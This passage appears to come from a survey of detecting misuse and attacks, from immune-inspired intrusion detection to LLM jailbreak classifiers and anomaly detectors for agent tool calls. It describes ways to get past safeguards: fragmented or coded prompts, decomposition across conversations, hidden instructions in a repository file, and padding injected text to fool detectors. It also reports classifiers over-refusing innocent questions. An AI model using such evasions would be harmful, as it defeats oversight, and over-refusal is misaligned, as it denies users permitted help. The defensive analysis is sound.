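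Greensmith and Aickelin then shifted the signals in time by up to 20 seconds. When the signals came after the items, the algorithm still identified the right programs at delays of up to almost 10 seconds, and it did best at two to four seconds. When the signals came before the items, it misclassified both harmless and harmful programs, because a cell has no record of signals that arrived before it started collecting. The method therefore suits harm that shows up shortly after its cause, which they considered typical of real intrusions.

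### A scan and a web browser at the same time

In the ping-scan tests, the innocent file transfer never ran during a scan. In *Dendritic Cells for SYN Scan Detection*, Greensmith and Aickelin (2007) tested the algorithm on a harder task. Computers normally open a connection in three steps. A SYN scan sends the first message and breaks off once the reply shows whether the port is open, so ordinary system logs contain no trace of it.

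The team used seven signals. The two known-bad signals were "unreachable" errors and the messages that machines send to refuse or break off a connection. The two danger signals were the number of packets sent and the share that used the TCP protocol. The two safe signals were a steady sending rate and a normal packet size, since packets shrink during a scan. The inflammation signal was a remote login with full administrator rights. The scan covered all ports on 254 addresses, about 70 of which had a machine available. The two recordings together contained more than 1.3 million items.

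One recording imitated a scan at night, with nobody using the computer. Both nmap and the terminal scored above 0.5 for the first 40,000 of about 130,000 recorded items. Their scores then dropped, although the scan was still running. The scan had slowed so much that the machine's behaviour hardly changed, and the algorithm treated this as a sign of safety. An attacker could exploit this by scanning slowly and steadily from the start, as with LISYS.

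In the other recording, someone was browsing with Firefox, downloading files, chatting and receiving email during the scan. The algorithm detected nmap, but it also gave high scores, at times the maximum of 1, to Firefox, which was harmless but active during the scan. Over the whole session both programs averaged 0.16, so no cut-off could have separated them.

Greensmith and Aickelin suggested also considering how many items each program had produced. At the height of the scan, nmap accounted for nearly 90% of them and Firefox for less than 10%. Using these counts would have helped here, but it would make busy innocent programs look more suspicious and an attacker's program look less suspicious if it made few system calls. The Danger Project had set out to reduce false alarms, but in its most realistic scan test the algorithm could detect that something was wrong with the machine without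 reliably identifying the program responsible.

### A straight line between safe and dangerous

In 2009, Thomas Stibor, who had earlier criticised negative selection, and three colleagues showed that the algorithm's signal processing amounts to a linear classifier, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a fixed value. In the deterministic version, a cell's result is positive exactly when the danger signals it has received add up to more than twice the safe signals. On a graph with danger on one axis and safety on the other, a straight line divides alarms from non-alarms.

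Most linear classifiers learn their weights from examples, but the dendritic cell algorithm's weights are fixed in advance. There are also some problems that no linear classifier can solve. For example, if both a flood of packets and complete silence indicate trouble, a rule that adds the same amount of suspicion for every packet can flag either one but not both.

Gu, Greensmith and Aickelin (2013), in *Theoretical Formulation and Analysis of the Deterministic Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, replied that the algorithm is not just a collection of linear classifiers. They argued that the weighted sum only shows whether something went wrong, and that the algorithm's main purpose is to link the problem to particular items by combining many cells that cover different periods. This defence is reasonable, since an ordinary linear classifier does not identify which program caused the trouble, but it relies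 on the part of the algorithm that had failed with Firefox.

Greensmith and Aickelin had already accepted much of the criticism. They were among the co-authors when Gu, Feyereisl and colleagues (2011), in *Quiet in Class*, called it a "severe blow" to the algorithm in its current form and tested whether the rest of the design made up for it. The study used artificial data in which a system alternated between two states, with random noise added to the measurements. It had 100 datasets, ranging from complete overlap between the states to clear separation, each with 1,000 measurements for training and 1,000 for testing. The team compared four methods, listed here from worst to best:

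1. A standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) that judged each measurement alone.
2. The dendritic cell algorithm.
3. The same standard classifier, with its decisions averaged over a period that varied with the strength of the signals, as in a dendritic cell.
4. The same standard classifier, with its decisions averaged over a period of fixed length.

The algorithm beat the plain classifier because it averages out noise over time. Once the classifier could do this too, the algorithm lost its advantage. Its variable averaging period, copied from biology, also did worse than a fixed one. Gu and colleagues warned that "fixing" the algorithm might "eradicate it entirely", because each improvement would replace another of its parts with a standard technique.

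The study used artificial data, gave the standard classifiers training data that the dendritic cell algorithm does not use, and did not test how well the algorithm identifies the items responsible. Still, it is strong evidence that the benefit came from looking at more than one moment, which does not require ideas from immunology.

### Who decides what counts as danger

Supporters often present the lack of a training phase as an advantage. Gu, Greensmith and Aickelin (2013), in *The Dendritic Cell Algorithm for Intrusion Detection*, argue that it saves time and, together with the simple arithmetic, makes the algorithm suitable where speed is important. But the algorithm still depends on knowledge of the attack, which in the scan tests came from people who knew that scans produce small packets and "unreachable" errors. They had effectively described the attack in advance, and the swapped-signal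 experiment shows what can happen if the description is wrong.

Gu and colleagues tried three statistical methods for choosing signals automatically. On the breast cancer data, signals chosen by hand gave 96% recall and a 3% false-positive rate. The first method, which uses the combinations of measurements that vary most, gave 99% recall and no false positives. The second, which chose measurements by their correlation with the correct answers, gave 93% recall but a 21% false-positive rate. The third gave few false positives but only 79% recall.

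The team then used KDD 99, a much larger dataset of network connections. Signals chosen by hand and standard machine-learning methods both gave good results. The results of the automatic methods varied from one part of the data to another, and the correlation method again had many false positives. Automation also required a training phase, and not needing one had been one of the algorithm's main attractions.

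Matzinger's theory has the same gap. The body has an evolved answer, whether or not immunologists know it, but a programmer has to choose one for every new task.

### Variants and later uses

The early versions calculated their scores only after all the data had come in, which is too late to stop an attack. Gu and colleagues therefore divided the cells' output into segments and calculated scores for each one. Segments also help catch a program that behaves badly only briefly, which an average over a whole day could hide. The length of a segment is a compromise, since long segments can miss brief attacks and short ones can produce false alarms. Another variant uses a single cell that produces a verdict after every step, so it responds immediately but no longer smooths out noise.

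Outside computer security, the algorithm has mostly been used to detect faults. Widhalm, Goeschka and Kastner (2023), in *A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks*, report growing interest in danger theory for networks of small, battery-powered sensors. The algorithm suits these devices because it needs little memory or energy. An early application was to detect sensors that were misbehaving because of an attack. Later, it was also used to detect faults in industrial machinery and wind turbines. In the wind turbine study, negative selection found about as many faults as the dendritic cell algorithm but raised more false alarms, which gives some support to the original aim of the Danger Project.

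The best results come from a robotic system whose signals included energy use, battery level, temperature and whether the robot had completed its tasks. The detector found 98% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 0.128%. These signals are closer to real damage than packet counts, because an overheating part or an unfinished task is a problem in itself. But if only one case in 10,000 were a real fault, as in the earlier example of misuse, this detector would raise about 13 false alarms for every correct one.

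Widhalm and colleagues found that even the most sophisticated versions of the algorithm need a person to choose the signals, or at least supervise the choice. They concluded that the input data is often the essential part, and that the algorithm is mostly a way to assess it automatically. This agrees with the results on scans, where changing the signals made far more difference than changing the version.

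As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a danger-theory detector on conversations with a language model. A designer could treat each message as an item and take the signals from the whole session, but an innocent question asked during an attack would be blamed too, as Firefox was. Treating each account as an item would avoid this, but timing would still be a problem. The algorithm works when signs of trouble follow their cause within seconds, but someone who has collected the parts of a phishing kit may not use them until days later, on another computer.

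Safe signals would also be easier to fake in a conversation than in a robot. In the deterministic version, one unit of safe signal cancels two units of danger signal. If polite wording or ordinary homework questions counted as safe signals, an attacker could mix enough of them with the harmful requests to keep every verdict at or below zero.

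## Content classifiers: from single outputs to whole exchanges

A content classifier checks prompts and replies against a description of forbidden material, which makes it a form of signature detection. The description can range from a few phrases written by an analyst to a neural network trained on a huge number of examples. Both kinds of classifier are already used to protect commercial language models, unlike the dendritic cell algorithm.

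### Updates modelled on malware protection

The networking company Cisco built its monitor the way antivirus companies build theirs. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that no known method stops every new attack on a language model, so defenders should try to shorten the time between an attack's appearance and the release of a detection for it. Cisco uses both machine-learning detectors and hand-written patterns, because the detectors generalise better but often miss attacks unlike those in their training data and are slow to retrain.

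Every night a program collects the past day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports. It gives each item a priority score between 0 and 5:

$$P = \frac{T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E}{3}$$

*T* is the priority of the attack technique, *M* the priority of the models it affects, and *S* the credibility of the source. *E* combines how easily an attacker could use the technique with how easily Cisco could write a signature or find training data for it. An item with a high enough score becomes an update as follows:

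1. A language model drafts a report on how the attack works and whether a signature would suit it. A human analyst corrects the report.
2. The analyst writes a rule in YARA, a tool for describing malware, which can combine words, character patterns and logical conditions.
3. The team runs the new set of rules over its whole store of collected prompts and compares the matches with those of the old set. Unexpected matches suggest that the rule would block legitimate use.
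4. After another test on a staging copy of the system, the team releases the rule to customers gradually. It can first run the rule in shadow mode, in which a detector reads live traffic but blocks nothing.
5. The old version stays available, so the team can switch back at once if something goes wrong.

Meanwhile, another program applies the new technique to a stock of harmful requests to produce training examples for the machine-learning detectors. A retrained detector goes through a similar release over several days or weeks. It needs more care than a single rule, whose effect is easy to predict, because retraining can change how it classifies prompts unrelated to the new attack.

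All this testing relies on correct labels. Swanda and colleagues point out that the error rate in the labels on innocent prompts must be lower than the target false-positive rate. If one in 100 of those labels is wrong, nobody can confirm that a detector wrongly flags only one innocent prompt in 1,000.

Swanda and colleagues report no detection rate, no false-positive rate and no typical delay between discovery and release. Their account shows that a company can run such a system, but not how much misuse it catches. The nightly search also cannot find techniques that attackers keep private.

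### From a written list to a trained classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get around a model's training to refuse. They start from a list of forbidden subjects instead of a collection of known attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them.

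Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) generates training data for classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what a model may and may not discuss. The paper's example permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. A language model that has not been trained to refuse writes prompts in every category, along with harmless and harmful replies. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks. The researchers add harmless prompts from contractors and train the classifiers on the whole collection. To cover a new threat, they edit the list and generate new examples.

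The classifier needs the permitted half of the list to learn where the boundary lies. Without it, the classifier would block too many harmless questions about chemistry.

The February 2025 version has two classifiers. One reads the prompt, and the other reads only the reply, as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off.

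Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000, and 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The best participant got six fully detailed answers across all their reports.

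Sharma and colleagues argue that partial leaks are less useful for a process with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. But the steps are probably not independent, since a trick that works on one question is likely to work on similar ones.

A bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have used it. The better-known figures for cost and refusals come from a later version that covered only chemical weapons and that those 183 people never attacked. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, this version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which was not statistically significant. When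 the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, so covering more subjects evidently led to more refusals of innocent users.

Anthropic then let the public attack a version focused on chemical weapons for a week. After about 3,700 hours of attempts by 339 experienced participants, four had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Unlike real attackers, the participants had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas under Cisco's approach the first success would have led to an update.

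### Reading the reply together with the prompt

Some of the remaining attacks worked because one classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the reply, and each looked harmless on its own. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a long prompt and have the model put them together. The prompt could also set up a code, so that the reply seemed to discuss food flavourings when it was really about dangerous chemicals.

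Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The large difference between the two worried the team because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

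Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then keeps judging the reply in light of it. They didn't need a new training method, because the old input classifier did this well when they gave it both the prompt and the reply. But it was a larger model than the old output classifier, so the system needed 50% more compute to run.

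To reduce compute, the team added a first classifier that uses less of it. This classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the more accurate one. Many false positives are acceptable at this stage because passing an exchange on does not refuse it. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this change cut the system's compute use by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

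### A probe inside the model

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with an activation probe. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

$$p_t = \sigma(v \cdot a_t + b)$$

Here *a*<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at token *t*, *v* holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The guarded model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running even a small separate model takes roughly 8 billion.

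Training the probe was complicated by the labels, which apply to a whole exchange. Two conversations may begin with the same innocent paragraph and then diverge, one into homework and the other into weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. The team therefore gave each position in the text a weight that depends on its current score *z*:

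$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Positions that the probe scores as harmless then count for very little, so training does not penalise low scores before the harmful part begins. It does heavily penalise a confident alarm in an innocent conversation. The team also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not set off an alarm.

In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The combination let fewer attacks through than either alone because the two make different mistakes. They agreed less often about which jailbreak attempts were harmful than two separate classifiers did.

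The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
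| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computing. The final system needs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier did, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run one of the company's large models.

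The refusal rate comes from a month in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic describes this as an 87% improvement on the earlier 0.38%. But the improvement is only about a third compared with the separate classifiers in the table, which refused 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Even at 0.05%, most refusals will be false alarms if real weapons requests are rare enough.

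The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, and no universal one. Chance has a large effect on counts this small. If the exchange classifier were no more robust than the separate classifiers, a result as good as its 2 serious jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts would still occur about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems combined had 8 in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old design, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

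### What a wider context leaves out

The exchange classifier uses more context than its predecessor, but it still raises alarms by comparing its input with a learned description of forbidden content. The probe does the same, using the model's activations instead of the text.

A classifier therefore does not flag a subject missing from its list, however harmful that subject is. One trained on weapons would miss the phishing kit from the earlier example even if the user asked for all of it in one message. A decomposition attack spread over separate conversations also has a good chance of getting past the classifier.

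The classifier also has trouble judging intent. A vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon may ask the same question in the same words, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. But a classifier that doesn't wait for signs of damage can stop a reply before it has helped anybody. This is a good reason to accept some false alarms for weapons that could kill thousands of people.

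### Developments later in 2026

Automated attacks soon improved. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* presented what its authors believe is the first fully automated method to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The method is hard to stop in any single interaction, but it sets off many flags while searching for a jailbreak, so the paper recommends monitoring interactions in batches as well. Anthropic has since met its goal of building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company compared the two on its biological weapons classifiers, using bounties that ran from April to September 2026.

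When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it extended the classifiers to hacking and to distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's explanation that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, now answers flagged requests instead of them simply being refused, and that the user is told. This inconveniences an innocent user much less than a refusal, so Anthropic could accept far more false positives. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that under 5% of sessions are affected.

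At launch the classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" was sent to the weaker model, though Anthropic soon fixed this. The company had set the threshold low on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a classifier with this "safety margin" also blocks requests that are probably innocent, so an attacker who gets slightly past it reaches only material that is unlikely to be dangerous.

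The same announcement describes an update much like Cisco's. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it, however accurate it is. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

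*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to cover a much wider range of harms. After each reply, a short instruction asks Claude to assess the conversation, including the type of harm and how urgently a person should review it. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs only a few extra tokens. At a 1% false-positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both miss. The monitor is also the model being monitored, so a jailbreak that misleads Claude during the conversation might mislead its assessment too. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that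 Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

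## Detectors that learn the normal tool use of AI agents

A content classifier needs a description of what is forbidden, but nobody can list every way of misleading an AI agent. Several research groups have therefore returned to building detectors that learn normal behavior. This approach suits agents better than chat because agents act by calling tools, and each call leaves a record much like the system calls that Forrest's team profiled in the 1990s.

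### From tool calls to a profile

Suppose a patient reports a sore ankle to an agent that tells patients which hospital department to visit. The agent calls one tool to fetch a list of accepted symptom keywords, a second to match the keywords to departments, and a third to get the orthopaedic department's checklist. A gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, can log the name, input and output of every call, in order. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses only this log, because whoever monitors an agent often cannot see its prompts or reasoning.

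A detector that records only the names of the tools an agent calls loses most of the evidence of an attack. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors by their AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked run above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). Detectors given tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the inputs reached about 0.64. Those given embeddings of the inputs and responses, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, reached at least 0.89. The attacks mostly changed what the agent sent and received rather than which tools it called. Even with the text, one detector found only 37% of the attacks that changed nothing but a tool's input, for example by swapping one file path for another.

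Harmful and harmless runs can also have the same order of calls. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that flagged agents for recalling something from memory and then sending a message. An agent tricked into leaking data does this, but so does one that looks up a deadline and emails its own team. The detector flagged 41.2% of ordinary harmless sessions because the two cases differ only in the recipient's address, which the detector did not read.

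### Rules learned from a clinic's routine

TraceAegis builds its profile from normal runs and then checks new runs against it:

1. It gives each tool a level according to where the tool comes in the runs. Tools that can come in either order share a level. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent may fetch the orthopaedic checklist before or after the psychiatric one, so those two tools are on the same level.
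2. It splits each run into small units that follow the levels. That patient's run becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.
3. A language model writes a rule for each unit and merges the rules of units that use the same tools. "Knee pain leads to orthopaedics" and "arm pain leads to orthopaedics" become one rule.
4. When a new run comes in, TraceAegis checks whether each of its units has occurred before. If they all have, a language model checks whether they also satisfy the rules.

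The check on units would flag an agent that fetched a checklist before reading the symptoms. The check on rules would flag one that sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even though its tool calls came in a familiar order.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on this clinic agent and on one that files purchase requests for a car maker, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs of each. The abnormal runs included malicious tool responses, improper user requests and wrong matches between symptoms and departments. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 for the clinic and from 0.74 to 0.94 for purchasing, depending on which language model did the checking. Every model did worse without the learned profile. Splitting the runs into units was especially important, because without it the rules for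 different departments got mixed together and the best clinic score fell from 0.97 to 0.76.

The best clinic result had a precision of 0.967 and a recall of 0.963 on a test set in which about half the runs were abnormal. This implies a false-positive rate of roughly 3%. If only 2% of runs were abnormal, precision would be about 37%.

TraceAegis was also tested in an exercise at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. In one attack, a configuration file in a public code repository contained hidden instructions. After reading the file, the agent wrote its report before its final check, not after. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies of this general kind. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the exercise, so we don't know how many normal runs it would flag.

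The clinic agent follows a fixed workflow, which is close to ideal for this method. New runs can also add relationships between tools to the profile but never remove any, so if an attack gets into the supposedly normal runs, TraceAegis will go on accepting it. *AgentGuardian* (2026) proposes a stricter use of the same idea, allowing the agent to follow only the tool sequences it used during a trial period. This could prevent some attacks outright, but it could also block legitimate tasks that nobody tried during the trial.

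### A network that rebuilds normal runs

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a recurrent autoencoder instead of written rules. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the input from them. If it is trained only on normal runs, it should rebuild those well and abnormal ones badly, so the error indicates how unusual a run is. A recurrent network processes the steps in order and updates its summary of the run after each one.

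A sensible sequence of steps can still be wrong for the task. A second part of the network therefore compares the run with the user's request. During training, it learns to place each request close to its own run and far from the runs that belong to other requests. The network minimises

$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

where the first term penalises a poor match between request and run, and the second penalises errors in rebuilding the run. With reconstruction alone, F1 was 0.75. With matching alone it was 0.82, and with both it was 0.92. How well a run suited the request was therefore more informative than whether its steps formed a familiar sequence.

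The network trained on 5,752 normal runs, but its alarm threshold came from a validation set that also contained artificial anomalies, so the detector did not learn from normal runs alone. GPT-5 created the anomalies by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into a normal run. In one example, an agent handling a phone customer's roaming charges searches for new apps to download. Most of the main results come from anomalies made in the same way, which probably helped the detector. It achieved F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94 on two such datasets.

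Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections. It flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked runs and 92% of 184 records of failures in multi-agent systems. But neither collection contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Trajectory Guard did worse on long runs. Its F1 was 0.96 for runs of two to five steps and 0.87 for runs of 11 or more, because it summarizes every run in 128 numbers, regardless of length. This is a serious limitation for catching misuse spread over many steps. Its main advantage is speed. It takes about 32 milliseconds per run, while the fastest of the language models that Advani tried as judges took 557. The most accurate judge did only slightly better on the artificial anomalies, with an F1 of 0.95 against Trajectory Guard's 0.92.

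### Normal examples or labelled attacks

Another detector, *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), sets even its threshold from normal runs. It turns each run into a graph of its steps and the links between them, groups the normal runs into 150 clusters, and flags any new run that is too far from the nearest cluster. Many clusters help because normal runs differ a lot from one another, and recall dropped by about a third with a single cluster.

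Skynet had a false-positive rate of 0.89%. It found every anomaly in two benchmarks and 82.7% of those in a third, ATBench, which has a wider range of attacks and failures. But the normal runs came from one dataset and the anomalies from others, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise which dataset a run came from. Zhang and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on ATBench, where it found only 34.6% of the anomalies at a false-positive rate of 3.4%. Rules that work for a clinic's routine apparently work poorly on more varied tasks.

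Other detectors learn from labelled examples of both good and bad runs. For *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 57,000 runs, roughly half of which contained a planted fault, such as a reasoning error, a pointless loop or a failure to stop when the task was finished. The model detects faults and identifies the step where the run went wrong, so that the agent can return to the previous step and try again. It achieved an F1 of 82% and correctly located the fault in 54% of cases, while general-purpose models without this training located fewer than 10%. On a type of task absent from its training, it still detected faults with an F1 of 83%, but located only 38% of them.

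Despite its name, TrajAD is closer to signature detection in the broad sense, because it learned from examples of what to flag. Zavrak's detectors also learned from labelled attacks, and their results show a risk of this approach. A detector that saw only tool names and similar details mostly learned which tools went with which task. Its AUC was 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data, but 0.64 when the test tasks were new.

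### When the user is the attacker

Most of these detectors are meant to catch agents that have malfunctioned or that an outsider has hijacked through prompt injection. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the user is trustworthy, exclude jailbreaks, and consider only agents built for a specific purpose. Some of the abnormal runs in the TraceAegis test, however, began with a user asking the clinic agent to do something improper, such as search for sensitive files. TraceAegis can flag such actions because they are not part of the clinic agent's normal work.

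A general-purpose coding agent has no such narrow routine. If a user asks it for a counterfeit login page, it writes files, starts a web server and tests a form, as it does for honest web developers. Comparing the agent's actions with the request, as Trajectory Guard does, does not help either, because the agent is doing what the user asked.

A malicious user also has more control than someone who plants an injection. The user can see where the agent stops and rephrase the request, or spread the work over several runs that each look normal. Zavrak found that jailbreaks were among the hardest attacks to detect, although the dataset was not designed to represent malicious users. A profile of normal tool use is therefore better at protecting honest users from hijacked agents than at catching malicious users, whose misuse shows in what the agent's actions would accomplish.

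### Precision when attacks are rare

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard, Skynet, TrajAD and Zavrak's detectors. In the test sets that mixed good and bad runs, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the runs. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector.

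Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests. All the detectors they trained learned from labelled attacks, so the results apply most directly to detectors of that type. The main training data came from *AgentDrift* (2026), for which Pinjari and Saint-Germain generated 12,536 artificial agent runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. In the attacked runs, the attacker controls something the agent reads but not the user's instruction. The collection also includes attacks that the agent resisted and "hard negatives", harmless runs that resemble attacks. *DriftNet* (2026), which describes a detector trained on the same data, gives the example of a run in which the agent has to deal with a genuine security warning.

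One of the detectors was a simple statistical model that combined counts of each tool with ten measurements of behaviour, such as the length of the run and the number of different tools. Its AUC was 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was only 0.076. In 1,000 sessions, 20 of them attacked, it would raise about 203 alerts, of which about 15 would be correct. A recurrent network that also used the order of the tools had an AUC of 0.936 and a precision of 0.238, but it found only 68% of the attacks.

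Precision also depended on which harmless runs were in the test. The simple model flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. A company whose agents handle many genuine security warnings could therefore get far more false alerts than it would expect from the published figures.

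The same arithmetic applies to detectors that learn only from normal runs. Skynet's results on ATBench imply a precision of about 65% when 2% of runs are attacks. That would be useful, but it depends on the false-positive rate staying below 1% on an organisation's own traffic.

### Tools the detector has never seen

Organisations keep giving their agents new tools. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding a growing share of the tool names from detectors they had already trained. When all the tools were familiar, the simple model had an AUC of 0.879, against 0.830 for a version that used only the behavioural measurements. The two were about level when 48% of calls used familiar tools, and the simple model fell behind, with an AUC of 0.787, when none did. The recurrent network went from best of the three to worst, as its AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its false-positive rate rose from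 4.5% to 74%. The rankings changed when the share of calls using familiar tools was somewhere between 78% and 48%.

This happened mostly because the recurrent network represents every unfamiliar tool by the same "unknown" symbol but had not been trained on that symbol, so its response was largely arbitrary. Abbasi and colleagues fixed much of the problem by randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with the symbol during training. The false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% however many tools were new. The AUC still fell to 0.794 when every tool was new, because the network no longer had information about which tools were used.

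A detector can also avoid the problem by reading a tool's name as ordinary text. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt the design from *DriftNet*, which turns each step into an embedding, and tested it on entire fields of work left out of training. Its AUC stayed above 0.9, so it still ranked runs well, but its alarm threshold no longer suited the data. In banking it found only 34.5% of attacks, and in web browsing its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. An organisation would therefore have to check the threshold on its own traffic.

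Much of what the simpler detectors had learned about behaviour was the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker partly controls. Adding 1,200 characters to each injected text cut the simple model's recall from 77% to 3% and the recurrent network's to zero. The team did not test whether the longer injections would still fool an agent.

The effect of new tools on detectors trained only on normal runs is largely untested. New tools should cause a more obvious problem for TraceAegis, because it flags any unit that has not occurred before. It would flag every unit containing a new tool, causing false alarms until the profile included that tool.

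### A second benchmark

The hardest test was on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial models. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 harmless ones to compare detectors trained on AgentDrift with detectors of the same design trained on other AgentDojo tasks.

| Detector | AUC on AgentDrift | AUC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo |
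|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural measurements | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embeddings of each step | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words in the run | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The last column shows that the hijacked runs were not inherently hard to recognise. Sommer and Paxson's point that machine learning is best at finding things similar to its training examples evidently applies here too.

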